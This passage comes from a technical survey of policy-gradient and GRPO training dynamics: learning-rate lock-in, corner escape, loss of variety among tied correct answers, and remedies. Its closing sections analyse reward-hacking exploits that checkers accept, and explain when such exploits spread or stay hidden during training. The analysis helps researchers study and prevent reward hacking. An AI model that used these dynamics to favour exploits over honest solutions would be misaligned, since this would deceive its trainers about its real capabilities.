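| Reduction if the share falls like T^(−Δ/η) | 16-fold | 4-fold | 2-fold | 1.3-fold |

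The last row uses a conjecture by Baudry and colleagues that, on hard bandits, the average of (1 − p)² in round t falls like t^(−Δ/η). The measured shares fit this well, though least well at the lowest rate, where only about six runs had failed after 20,000 rounds.

If the same power law continued, the share at a learning rate of 0.5 would take about 18 billion rounds to fall from 15.5% to 1%. This is finite-horizon lock-in, because all of these runs would eventually switch to the better arm.

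A very small learning rate also increases regret, because regret in successful runs is proportional to ln(T)/η. If a lower bound on the gap is known, the rate can be set just below that bound. If the gap is unknown, Baudry and colleagues recommend a rate of √(ln T/T) for two arms, which keeps regret on the order of √(T ln T) for every gap. For a horizon of 20,000 rounds, this rate is about 0.022.

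### More arms

With K arms, Baudry and colleagues prove that the learning rate η also has to shrink in proportion to 1/K if regret is to stay logarithmic on every bandit with a given gap. Their proof starts from an easy bandit in which the best arm always gives a reward of 0 and the others always give −Δ. Regret on this bandit is about ln(T)/η, regardless of the number of inferior arms. But by a classical lower bound, a learner that does well on every bandit has to test each inferior arm often enough to rule it out, so its regret on the easy bandit must grow with the number of arms. If η is too large, the learner tests the inferior arms too little, and its regret on some other bandit grows polynomially with T.

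The update causes this problem because, for a given probability of choosing the best arm, that arm's logit changes in the same way whether there is one other arm or 100 identical ones. The policy can therefore concentrate on one arm just as quickly with 100 alternatives as with one, even though there are many more arms to compare.

Baudry and colleagues conjecture from these two limits that the critical rate is near 2Δ/K. They prove that slightly lower rates are enough if all inferior arms have the same gap, but could not prove this for unequal gaps.

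Another experiment used a bandit with ten arms, one paying ±1 with mean 0.1, one always paying 0 and eight always paying −1. The regret of individual runs formed two clusters. Successful runs had regret close to the predicted multiple of ln(T)/η, so their regret fell as the learning rate η rose. Failed runs stayed away from the best arm. At the highest rate, 0.5, they made up about 30% of the total, so hardly any runs had regret near the average.

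### Two good arms among many poor ones

The unequal gaps matter. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* replaces the separate rounds with a continuous random process with the same average drift and variance. Its analysis gives the same threshold, η < Δ, for two arms, but with more arms, avoiding one kind of failure can require a rate on the order of Δ².

The failure occurs when two arms have nearly equal rewards and all the others are much worse. Suppose the best arm has a reward of 1 and a probability of 30%, the second has a reward of 0.99 and a probability of 32%, and the rest have a reward of 0. The policy's expected reward is about 0.617. On average, the best arm's logit rises by η × 0.30 × 0.383 = 0.115η per round and the second arm's by η × 0.32 × 0.373 = 0.119η. The best arm falls further behind because both rewards are well above the policy's expected reward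 and the second arm is slightly more likely to be chosen. This can't happen with only two arms, where the average drift always favours the better one.

A small early lead therefore grows while the probabilities of the poor arms shrink toward zero. The gap contributes an amount proportional to Δ to the initial lead, and noise contributes an amount proportional to √η. Both contributions then grow by about the same factor, so if √η is much larger than Δ, which of the two arms comes to dominate is a matter of chance. Once the poor arms are gone, the problem is effectively a two-armed bandit, but the policy may already put almost all its probability on the worse arm.

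The paper proves that regret is then proportional to ΔT, provided the number of arms is at least a constant times ln(T/Δ) and the learning rate lies between a constant times Δ² and a constant divided by K. Simulations of the ordinary discrete algorithm with a gap of 0.002 show the same behaviour, but not with only three arms, which suggests that the failure needs many poor arms.

### Whether the conditions conflict

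The learning rates in the 2025 and 2026 papers look incompatible. In the table, Δ is the smallest gap, Δ_max is the largest, and T is the horizon.

| Analysis | Setting | Learning rate that is small enough |
|---|---|---|
| Baudry and colleagues | Two arms, discrete rounds | About Δ |
| Baudry and colleagues | K arms with equal gaps, discrete rounds | About 2Δ/(K + 2) |
| *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* | K arms, continuous time | Δ² / (8 ln(2T²)) |
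| Lattimore | K arms, discrete rounds, rewards from 0 to 1 | Δ² / (120 Δ_max ln(TK)) |
| *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* | K arms, continuous time, noise variance 1 | Below 2Δ/K |
| *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* | K arms, discrete rounds, rewards and baselines from 0 to 1 | Δ/(2K) |

Baudry and colleagues prove that the learning rate must shrink like 1/K, where K is the number of arms, while Lattimore's condition depends on K only through a logarithm and so allows a rate above their bound when K is very large. The two results are compatible because they treat the horizon differently. Baudry and colleagues fix the learning rate and let the horizon go to infinity. Lattimore chooses the rate for a given horizon and proves nothing about later rounds. As the horizon grows, the chosen rate shrinks and eventually falls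 below the 1/K bound. The diffusion analysis had suggested that the difference between continuous and discrete time might explain the discrepancy, but Lattimore's later result is for discrete rounds and does not need the 1/K bound either.

The other apparent conflict is over whether the learning-rate threshold depends on Δ or Δ². If all gaps are equal, Lattimore's Δ²/Δ_max equals Δ, so the square matters only when the gaps differ. But *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* allows unequal gaps and still proves logarithmic regret for every rate below 2Δ/K, the threshold Baudry and colleagues had conjectured. These rates include some at which the diffusion analysis proves linear regret.

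Both bounds can hold because the logarithmic bound also contains a constant that grows exponentially with the number of arms. For 20 arms, a smallest gap of 0.01, a largest gap of 1 and a learning rate of 0.0005, the constant is about 10⁴⁸. Regret can't exceed the number of rounds in this example, so the bound is uninformative until about round 10⁴⁸. The linear lower bound applies only while ln(T/Δ) is small compared with the number of arms, so it stops applying at a horizon that grows exponentially with the number of arms. A learner can therefore have linear regret for an extremely long time and logarithmic regret in the limit.

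The stricter condition also gives weak guarantees at ordinary horizons. In the same example with a horizon of one million, it requires a learning rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁷. With the constants in the proof, its regret bound improves on the trivial one only when the horizon reaches about 160 billion rounds. So we can't use any of these theorems to predict how a run of a million rounds will go in this example.

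*Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* does relax two other assumptions. If the learning rate is low enough to meet the paper's discrete-time condition, inferior arms may tie with each other, and the baseline may change between rounds if it depends only on past observations. A running average of past rewards meets this requirement, but GRPO's group mean doesn't, because it includes the reward of the response being scored.

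### Plateaus without sampling noise

A learner with exact gradients uses the true mean reward of every arm at each step, so chance does not affect its updates, but it can still take a long time to leave an inferior arm. In 2020, Jincheng Mei, Chenjun Xiao and colleagues proved that a learner following the exact softmax gradient approaches the best reward at a rate of 1/t, with a constant that can be exponentially bad near a policy that is almost certain of an inferior arm. In 2023, Gen Li and colleagues described the slow case more precisely. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, build on both results and call such policies corners, after the corners of the triangle of all possible policies for three arms.

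With two arms, when the better arm is rare, each exact gradient step lowers the odds against it by about 2ηΔ. With a reward gap Δ of 0.1 and a learning rate η of 1, it takes about 5,000 steps to get from odds of 1,000 to 1 back to even odds, and about 5 million steps from a million to 1. During a streak on the worse arm, each draw adds 2ηr to these odds, where r is that arm's reward. Undoing a long streak of n draws therefore takes about n × r/Δ exact steps, whatever the learning rate. If the worse arm's reward is 0.9 and the better arm's is 1, the recovery takes about nine times as many steps as the streak.

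A third, poor arm can make the plateau longer. Suppose three arms have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and probabilities of 0.1%, 98.9% and 1%. The poor arm pulls the expected reward down to 0.892, so the second arm has a small positive advantage of 0.008. Because the policy almost always picks this arm, its logit rises by about 0.0078η per step. The best arm has a larger advantage, 0.108, but its logit rises by only about 0.0001η because its probability is so low. The best arm's probability therefore falls relative to the second arm's, even though its logit rises.

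Near this corner, the best arm gains on the second only if it is at least four times as likely as the poor third arm. In general, the required ratio is the reward gap between the second and third arms divided by twice the gap between the first and second. The closer the two best arms are in reward, the larger the region in which the best arm initially falls further behind the second.

Mei and Osband started such a bandit with 94% of the probability on the worst arm, 5% on the second-best and 1% on the best. At first, the second-best arm's logit rose more than four times as fast as the best arm's, so the policy moved toward the second-best arm. The exact plain gradient needed over 7,000 steps to leave it.

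They also measured how the escape time depends on the gap, using rewards of 1, 1 − Δ and 0 and starting logits of −1, 5 and 1. (The paper gives the second arm's starting probability as about 94%, but these logits make it 98%.) As the gap shrank from 0.5 to 0.01, the escape time grew faster than 1/Δ, which they call consistent with the exponential lower bounds. Our own approximate solution of the equations gives an escape time of about 500/Δ² for small gaps, or about 5 million time units at a gap of 0.01. The escape time is therefore quadratic in 1/Δ but depends exponentially on the starting logits, since lowering the best arm's logit by 1 makes the escape about seven times as long.

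### A gated gradient and its limits

Mei and Osband analyse a remedy that reduces the influence of rare, bad arms. It multiplies each arm's term in the gradient by a weight

$$w(a) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{U(a)\,\ell(a)}{\tau}\right)$$

where U(a) is the arm's advantage, ℓ(a) = −ln π(a) measures how surprising the arm is, σ is the logistic function and τ is a temperature. They call the product of advantage and surprise "delight". A rare arm with a negative advantage gets a weight close to 0. As the temperature approaches zero, the rule drops every arm with a negative advantage and gives full weight to every arm with a positive one.

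In the example with probabilities of 0.1%, 98.9% and 1%, the zero-temperature rule still raises the best arm's logit by about 0.0001η per step, but lowers the second arm's logit by about 0.00002η. At a temperature of 1, the poor arm keeps about 2.5% of its weight, and the second arm's logit still rises 2.4 times as fast as the best arm's, compared with 72 times under the plain gradient. So the gate greatly weakens the trap but doesn't always remove it. The theorem for positive temperatures covers only policies that are close enough to the corner and give the best arm at least a 1/K share of the remaining probability. This policy gives it a smaller share.

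For the zero-temperature rule, Mei and Osband prove global convergence and bound the time until the best arm overtakes the corner arm j or the policy leaves the region that the proof covers:

$$\frac{4K}{\Delta_j\,\varepsilon_0}\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(j)}{\pi_0(\text{best})}, \qquad \varepsilon_0 = 1-\pi_0(j)$$

Here Δ_j is the difference in reward between the best arm and j. Mei and Osband describe the bound as logarithmic in the starting ratio of the two probabilities and as an exponential improvement on the plain gradient. But the bound also contains 1/ε₀, which is large exactly when the policy is close to the corner. With two arms, ε₀ is the best arm's probability. For a gap of 0.1 and a starting probability of 0.1%, the bound is about 550,000 time units, whereas the plain gradient escapes in about 5,000. The bound therefore doesn't prove that the remedy is faster. The evidence that it is faster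 comes from the local analysis of the poor arms' influence and from the simulations, in which the escape time grew almost in proportion to 1/Δ.

Mei and Osband also tested the remedy on a neural network that classifies images of handwritten digits and receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer. They first trained the network to give the same wrong digit for every image, for between 1 and 10,000 steps, and then trained it with rewards for another 10,000. The final error rose steadily with the length of the bad pretraining under the plain gradient but stayed flat under the gated gradient. They ran each setting 100 times, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

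The convergence proofs assume that each state has its own logits, which is not true of a neural network. Mei and Osband give an example in which the remedy fails without this assumption. A learner lands in one of two states with equal chance and can act or do nothing. Acting gives a reward of 10 in the first state and −100 in the second, while doing nothing gives 0 in both. A single parameter sets the probability p of acting in both states. The average reward is −45p, so the best policy is never to act.

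The exact plain gradient changes the parameter in proportion to −45p(1 − p), which is always negative, so p goes to zero. The zero-temperature rule drops the terms with a negative advantage, including the term for acting in the second state, which carries most of the loss. The change is then proportional to

$$5\,p\,(1-p)\,(1-11p)$$

This is positive when p is below 1/11 and negative above it, so the policy settles at p = 1/11 and loses about 4.1 per episode forever. At a temperature of 1, Mei and Osband found a similar resting point near p = 0.116. In this example, the remedy for slow escape causes a permanent lock-in that does not occur with the plain gradient.

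## Lock-in among equally rewarded answers

A mathematics problem usually has several correct solutions, and an automatic checker gives all of them the same reward. In bandit terms, these solutions are arms tied for best, a case that the proof in *Small steps no more* excludes. A policy that settles on one tied arm loses no reward, but it loses variety, which matters when a user samples many answers to a hard problem or when the tied answers differ in something the checker does not measure.

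### Three correct outputs out of twenty

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, trained a softmax policy with GRPO on a bandit with 20 outputs. Three outputs had a reward of 1 and the other 17 had a reward of 0. Each output had its own logit, so every output's probability could be tracked throughout training. They trained for 300 steps from each of three starting distributions over the outputs, with five random seeds for each.

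| Starting ratio of the correct outputs | Starting shares among correct outputs | Output that came to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | The first in three runs, the second in one, the third in one |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | 41%, 32%, 27% | The first in all five runs |
| 4 : 2 : 1 | 57%, 29%, 14% | The first in all five runs |

The total probability of a correct output stayed high in every case. Among the correct outputs, the final entropy (a measure of spread) was 16% of its maximum for the most uneven start and 32% for the mildly uneven one. At those levels, a single output makes up roughly 96% and 90% of the correct answers, respectively.

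Even with only five seeds, pure luck is an unlikely explanation. If the winner were random, with probabilities equal to the starting shares, the first output would win all five runs about 6% of the time from a share of 57%, and about 1% of the time from 41%.

### From a small lead to a rare answer

Lochab and colleagues explain the result in four steps. The first is unequal sampling. In a group of G responses, an output with probability π appears Gπ times on average, and the actual counts differ even when the probabilities are equal. Nine draws from three equally likely outputs split three ways evenly only 8.5% of the time. (A group with nothing but correct answers produces no update, so the imbalance counts only if the group also contains a wrong answer.)

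The second step is amplification. All correct responses in a group have the same advantage, A⁺. Because the advantages sum to zero, a correct output's logit rises by ηA⁺ for each copy in the group, and the logit of an absent output does not change. Four copies therefore raise a logit four times as much as one copy.

Third, the ratios diverge. For two correct outputs, Lochab and colleagues give the expected change as

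$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}\right] = \eta\,A^{+}\,G\,(\pi_1-\pi_2)$$

which is positive whenever the first output is ahead.

The last step toward lock-in comes when an output falls below the sampling threshold, where most groups don't contain it. An output with probability π appears in a group of G samples with probability 1 − (1 − π)^G, or about Gπ when π is far below 1/G. Groups without the output do nothing to raise its logit.

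Lochab and colleagues add that an absent output can only lose probability, but this is true only once correct answers dominate. Suppose one correct output has a probability of 20%, another has 5%, and a single wrong output has 75%. A group of eight contains two copies of the first and six of the wrong one, and η is 0.1. The update takes so much probability from the wrong output that the absent 5% output rises to 5.8%, though it falls further behind the other correct output, which rises to 33%.

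### Where a Pólya urn differs

Lochab and colleagues compare this process to a Pólya urn. In the simplest version, someone draws a ball, returns it and adds another of the same colour. Colours that come up early become more common, so they come up more often. Lochab and colleagues call the two dynamics identical, but the urn reinforces early leads less strongly.

As *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* recounts, the colour shares in a classic urn settle at random values, and no colour takes over completely. If the urn starts with one ball of each of two colours, every final split is equally likely. Monopoly, in which one colour receives every ball from some point on, requires feedback stronger than proportional. According to *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024), if a colour with j balls attracts new ones with weight F(j), monopoly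 is certain when the sum of 1/F(j) over all j is finite, and impossible otherwise. The sum is infinite for the classic urn, where F(j) = j, and finite for F(j) = j².

In the classic urn, a colour's expected share never changes, but a softmax policy's average update increases the share of the leading correct answer, because the update is proportional to that answer's probability. Each extra ball also changes the shares less as the urn fills, whereas at a constant learning rate, a given advantage always changes a logit by the same amount.

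Under a rival theory, GRPO does behave like the urn. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) models training as a flow in which each answer's probability grows at a rate proportional to that probability times the answer's advantage. Two correct answers then grow by the same factor and keep their ratio, so only sampling noise can erode variety, a process the paper calls neutral drift. The theories disagree because they use different gradients. The paper's flow is the natural gradient, which divides out the probability that gives the leading answer an extra push under the plain softmax gradient. A language model has shared weights and matches neither description exactly, so choosing between them requires measurements.

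*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) compares the probabilities of correct training samples before and after GRPO on 800 problems. Samples that were already likely tended to gain probability, while the least likely correct ones almost never did. Under neutral drift, the probabilities of all correct samples should have risen by about the same factor.

### How the drift fades

The formula for diverging ratios suggests that the leader pulls away faster and faster. But A⁺ is not constant. If M of the G responses are correct, it equals √((G − M)/M), which is zero when all of them are. Averaging over groups gives

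$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}\right] = \eta\,(q_1-q_2)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sqrt{M(G-M)}\right]$$

where q₁ and q₂ are the two outputs' shares of the correct answers. For groups of eight:

| Accuracy | Groups with both right and wrong answers | Drift, in units of η(q₁ − q₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 3.71 |
| 90% | 57% | 1.68 |
| 99% | 7.7% | 0.21 |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | 0.02 |

Once accuracy is high, cutting the error rate tenfold cuts the drift about tenfold. The wrong answers also disappear more and more slowly. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models GRPO with one good and one bad class of answer. In that model, the bad share p shrinks at a rate proportional to [p(1 − p)]² times the difference in average advantage.

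*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) shows that variety can disappear despite this fading. It analyses an idealised policy that has separate logits and follows the average update in infinitely small steps. If one correct answer starts strictly more probable than the other correct answers, accuracy approaches 100%, and so does that answer's share of the correct answers. The paper also shows that two variants of GRPO follow the same path at different speeds.

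Both results hold. With groups of fixed size, the share of wrong answers eventually falls like 1/t, and the drift falls with it. The sum of 1/t is infinite, so the leader's advantage over the others grows without limit, but slowly. By our calculation, with 17 equally likely wrong outputs, the error rate must fall about 170-fold, for example from 1% to 0.006%, for two correct answers to go from 60:40 to 99:1. A run that stops at 99% accuracy may therefore keep a good deal of variety, unless it lost that variety earlier.

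Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a much faster collapse, in which probability ratios grow exponentially. Exponential growth would require a constant advantage, but the advantage of every correct answer goes to zero as accuracy rises. They also argue that the outcome with the largest initial product of probability and advantage wins, even when rewards differ. Mei and Osband's bandit is a counterexample, because its second-best arm started with the larger product and the exact gradient still ended on the best arm. The starting probabilities determine the outcome only when rewards are exactly tied.

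### Whether the loss is irreversible

Lochab and colleagues' proof gives a finite expected wait for an answer that has fallen below the sampling threshold, although they call its loss irreversible. An answer with a probability of 0.1% appears in about one in 125 groups of eight, and it can gain from appearing only if the same group contains a wrong answer. At 99% accuracy, both happen in about one in 1,850 groups. The wait is finite provided that the answer's probability doesn't fall further in the meantime.

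It usually does fall further, and in this respect equal rewards are worse than being stuck on an inferior arm. When a policy is stuck on an inferior arm, a draw of the better arm has a larger advantage, and the long-run drift favours the better arm. When two answers earn equal rewards, the average update always favours the more probable one.

We can estimate the long-run behavior from the average path in the 20-output bandit. After one correct output has taken over, the probability of a rival correct output falls like t^(−0.94). These probabilities have an infinite sum, so the rival keeps appearing forever. The probability that it appears in a group with a wrong output falls like t^(−1.94), which has a finite sum, so at some point the rival is reinforced for the last time. After that, it appears only in groups where every answer is correct, and these do not reinforce it. On this estimate,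 "irreversible" is correct for the rival's share, but the reason given is wrong because the rival never stops appearing.

The argument also depends on sampling many groups for the same problem. In their language-model experiments, Lochab and colleagues made two passes through 10,000 problems with eight responses each time, or 16 responses per problem. An approach with a probability of 1% had only a 15% chance of appearing even once. Variety in those runs must therefore have shrunk mainly through the shared weights, as approaches reinforced on some problems became more likely on others. Reinforcement on other problems could also make a rare approach more likely again on a problem where the model never samples it.

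### Measured loss in language models

Measuring variety requires a rule for when two correct answers count as different. d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a benchmark whose checker identifies the type of each correct solution. Its five domains are graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles, Python programs, algebra and meal planning. They trained three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on 384 problems per domain, with eight passes and 16 responses per problem.

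For the largest model, variety fell in 14 of 15 combinations of domain and training algorithm. To separate variety from accuracy, the study counted the additional solution types that appeared in eight responses after the first success. This count fell by 98–99% for the smallest model and by 42–72% for the other two. Before training, the largest model solved 73 of 128 held-out Python problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, it did so on as few as 22.

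The smallest model's individual responses became more accurate during training, but few of its groups produced an update. Only 1.5% of its Python groups contained both right and wrong answers, and by the end all eight responses to a problem were identical. If the repeated answer was wrong, the group produced no update, so the policy was in finite-horizon lock-in on a failure. More sampling did not raise the share of problems the model solved within eight tries, which averaged 44% over the five domains after standard training and 43% after either 50% more training or groups of 24 responses.

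Commercial models also show little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol solved a set of graph-colouring problems correctly in all 1,024 attempts, but eight attempts at the same problem gave only 1.16 different colourings on average. Without measurements from before the model's reinforcement learning, we can't tell how much of the low variety came from that training.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) suggests that much of the diversity loss is avoidable. It finds that most updates in a standard run keep sharpening the policy without increasing the number of problems the model can solve, and that accuracy on held-out problems mostly levels off after the first few passes. Stopping training at that point would therefore sacrifice little accuracy.

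### What the corrections recover

Lochab and colleagues' remedy, UCPO, keeps the total advantage of the correct responses in a group unchanged but gives a larger share to the less probable ones. They compared it with GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved.

| Model | GRPO, one try | UCPO, one try | GRPO, 64 tries | UCPO, 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
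| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 |

UCPO gains 3 to 5 points at 64 tries, but the smallest model loses 2 points on a single try. If every response in a group is correct, the total advantage is zero and there is nothing to redistribute, so the correction fades together with the drift it opposes. UCPO also cannot reward an answer missing from the group. When d'Aliberti and colleagues tried untuned UCPO on their smallest model, the chance that two correct answers differed rose by at most 0.02 on average.

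Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the frequency of that outcome in the group, a method they call inverse probability scaling. The average update then moves the probabilities of two equally rewarded outcomes closer together. This works even if all the answers are correct. In a group with six copies of one correct answer and two of another, the scaled rewards are 1.33 and 4, so the rarer answer gets a positive advantage and the common one a negative one. On three tasks with a known set of valid answers, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with this scaling recovered 44%, 90% and 61% of them, compared with 16%, 32% and 10% under GRPO.

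The drawback is that the policy's probabilities become proportional to the rewards instead of concentrating on the best arm. With rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, it would keep choosing the 0.7 arm 41% of the time.

A simpler idea is to add a bonus for each pair of different answers in a group, but GRPO's baseline can cancel it. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that in a group of two, both responses receive the same bonus, so subtracting the group mean removes it entirely. With eight responses, GRPO gives the bonus 43% of its weight in the true gradient.

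An entropy bonus rewards spreading probability over all outputs, including wrong ones. At the exact optimum, each output's probability is proportional to e^(R/τ), where R is its reward and τ is the weight of the bonus. Wrong outputs therefore keep some probability at any τ above zero, so Lochab and colleagues are not quite right that a small enough bonus leaves them none. With three correct outputs, 17 wrong ones and τ = 0.2, the wrong outputs together keep 3.7% of the probability.

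The largest gains on ModeBench came from training that was not purely on-policy. d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each correct solution type that the model finds and regularly train on all stored examples with equal weight. This replay reinforces a type however rare it has become, but it cannot supply a type the model never found. Compared with Dr. GRPO alone, the share of problems solved within eight tries rose by 28 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model, and the chance that two correct answers differ rose by 0.13 to 0.29. For the smallest model, storing only the first success for each problem gave 58% of the gain in variety, so a large part of the benefit comes from retaining any success at all.

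### Exploits that tie with correct answers

A checker that accepts an exploit usually gives it the same reward as a correct answer. On a problem where both always pass, the exploit and the honest solution are tied arms. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove that when training adjusts only the weights of a fixed set of behaviours, the ratio between two equally rewarded ones keeps moving in favour of whichever was more common at the start. Whether that is the exploit or the honest solution, it gains on the other.

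Behaviours that earn the same reward in training can differ completely elsewhere. Barzdukas and colleagues demonstrate a related risk with a model trained to answer as one of two characters. The first character answers questions under the first label and refuses the same questions under the second, while the second character does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on the first label alone raised accuracy under that label from 40% to 63%. Accuracy under the second label fell from 40% to zero because the model now always responded as the first character. The two characters did not earn equal reward in this experiment, but here too the reward did not depend on what they did outside training.

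The remedies for lost variety also protect exploits. If a problem has five honest solution types and one exploit that the checker accepts, UCPO's target policy uses the exploit in one answer out of six. Replay would store the exploit the first time it succeeds and train on it as often as on each honest type. If a group of answers contains one exploit and seven copies of an honest answer, inverse probability scaling without a cap would give the exploit seven times the reward of each copy. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that greater diversity can preserve undesirable behaviour if the reward function rewards it.

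## How an established behaviour delays the discovery of an exploit

An exploit that earns more reward than the established behaviour can still take a long time to spread, and a run may end before it does. The established behaviour causes part of this delay. It leaves fewer samples for the exploit and raises the average reward that the exploit has to beat. It also produces groups of samples with equal rewards, which give the learner no signal. But an exploit can also be late because the starting model almost never produces it, or because reinforcing it on one problem doesn't make it more likely on others. Either cause would delay an exploit even without a strong established behaviour, so a late exploit alone is not evidence of lock-in.

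### Fewer samples for the exploit

Suppose each response is an exploit with probability ε and a training step draws N responses. The average number of steps until the first exploit appears is

$$\frac{1}{1-(1-\varepsilon)^N} \approx \frac{1}{N\varepsilon}$$

If 1 in 100,000 responses is the exploit on average and each step samples 256 responses, the chance of drawing it is about 0.26% per step and the average wait is about 390 steps. Half of runs draw the exploit within 271 steps, while 8% still have not drawn it after 1,000.

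So far this is only rarity. The incumbent adds to the wait when training makes it more common, because the probabilities of all other behaviours then shrink. If only the incumbent's logit rises, and its share of the samples goes from q₀ to q₁, the softmax multiplies every other probability by

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

When the probability of the established behaviour grows from 50% to 99%, the exploit becomes 50 times rarer. An exploit that started at 1 in 100,000 would then take about 19,500 steps on average to appear.

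One sample is also a long way from a takeover. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, track how common a trait is during training with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a behaviour that a response either shows or doesn't show, the equation reduces to

$$\Delta\varepsilon = \varepsilon\,(\bar\omega - 1)$$

where ω̄ is the average factor by which an update multiplies the probability of the responses that show it. An update that doubles the probability of a 1-in-100,000 exploit therefore adds only one exploit per 100,000 responses. A behaviour with a probability of exactly zero can't grow at all. The equation is an identity, so it doesn't predict ω̄.

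### Groups in which every reward is equal

If each response to a prompt succeeds with probability p and rewards are either 1 or 0, all G responses in a group have the same reward with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculate that half of all groups of eight have identical rewards when the success rate is 8.3%. By symmetry, the same is true at 91.7%.

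A frozen group can hide an exploit that the learner has already sampled. Like any tied answer, an exploit that earns the same reward as a correct answer can gain from a group only if another response in it fails. If the exploit appears once, this has probability 1 − p^(G−1), where p is now the incumbent's success rate. In groups of 16, this is 79% if the incumbent succeeds 90% of the time, 14% if it succeeds 99% of the time and 1.5% at 99.9%. For an exploit at 1 in 100,000, the average wait for a first sample that the learner can use therefore rises from 390 steps to about 2,800 at 99% and about 26,000 at 99.9%. (An exploit that pays more than a correct answer doesn't have this problem, because its presence makes the rewards unequal.)

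However, a frozen group does not deepen the commitment to the incumbent, because all its advantages are zero and it leaves a bandit's logits unchanged. *BV-Blend* (2026) proves that the advantages are zero even if the implementation adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.

The exploit's probability doesn't change during a streak of frozen groups, so the chance of not having drawn it falls exponentially. If that probability is 1 in 100,000 and each step samples 256 responses, the chance of not having drawn the exploit after 3,900 steps is about 1 in 20,000. Under the plain gradient without a baseline, this chance falls only as a power of time. In GRPO, the established behaviour gains probability in mixed groups, where its successes get positive advantages and failures get negative ones.

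In real training, as Aphale and Liu point out, an optimiser's momentum and weight decay keep changing the weights even when the rewards provide no gradient. They trained a coding model with 3 billion parameters after different amounts of supervised fine-tuning. The most heavily fine-tuned version began with the highest accuracy per try, but in one run its accuracy fell from 8.5% at step 50 to 2% at step 200. They attribute the decline to frozen groups and this continued drift in the weights. But if all problems were equally hard, about half of the groups would still have contained both successes and failures when the fall began, so freezing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

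A model can still be learning when many groups are frozen. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes a model with 32 billion parameters that got zero reward on 70% of its steps on hard competition mathematics. The team had already written the order to stop the run when they saw that the model was learning steadily from the mixed steps.

The same brake exists without groups. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study exact gradients under a checker that gives exploits and correct answers the same reward. Let p be the probability that the checker accepts a response and q the share of exploits among accepted responses. The log-odds of q then change at the rate

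$$p(1-p)\,(\ell + qD)$$

D measures how differently the model's parameters affect exploits and correct answers, and is never negative. The leakage ℓ is positive if the parameter changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct answers. The factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at 50% acceptance to 0.0099 at 99%, so if the bracketed expression stayed the same, the exploit's share would change about 25 times more slowly.

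While exploits are rare, q is tiny, and the sign of the leakage determines whether they become more or less common. In a bandit with one logit for the exploit and one for the correct answer, the bracket equals 2q − 1, so a rare exploit becomes rarer, as expected for tied arms. In a network, the leakage can be positive, in which case training on honest successes makes the exploit more common and speeds up the replacement of the established behaviour.

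### A higher average to beat

As with any arm, the exact gradient changes the exploit's logit by

$$\eta\,\varepsilon\,(r_E - v)$$

where r_E is the exploit's average reward and v is the policy's. As the incumbent improves, v rises and the exploit's lead shrinks. The lone brace that one of Lyu and colleagues' judges accepted on 63% of problems has a lead of 0.46 over a model that solves 17% of them. If the model improves to 50% before the brace has spread, the lead is only 0.13, and above 63% the average update makes the brace less likely. An exploit that always passes keeps a positive lead as long as the incumbent sometimes fails, but that lead also shrinks toward zero.

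GRPO divides the advantage by the group's standard deviation, which changes its size, but the advantage of a successful response still shrinks as more of the group succeeds. In a group of 16, an exploit that is the only success has an advantage of 3.87. If half of the group succeeds, its advantage is 1, and if only one response fails, it is 0.26. The first sample of an exploit therefore gets an advantage about 15 times as large on a problem the model otherwise never solves as on a problem it almost always solves.

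The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines rarity and reward lead in one equation. If π is a behaviour's share of the responses and L is the logarithm of its odds, then

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\,\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

Here g is the behaviour's lead over the alternatives, measured in standard deviations of reward within a group, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. For a small starting share π₀, solving the equation gives a time to reach 50% of roughly

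$$\frac{1}{2\,\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi_0}$$

Halving the exploit's reward advantage over the established behaviour doubles the delay, and cutting the exploit's starting probability tenfold makes the delay about ten times as long. Under the natural gradient, which removes the factor π from the update, the same cut in starting probability would add only a fixed number of steps.

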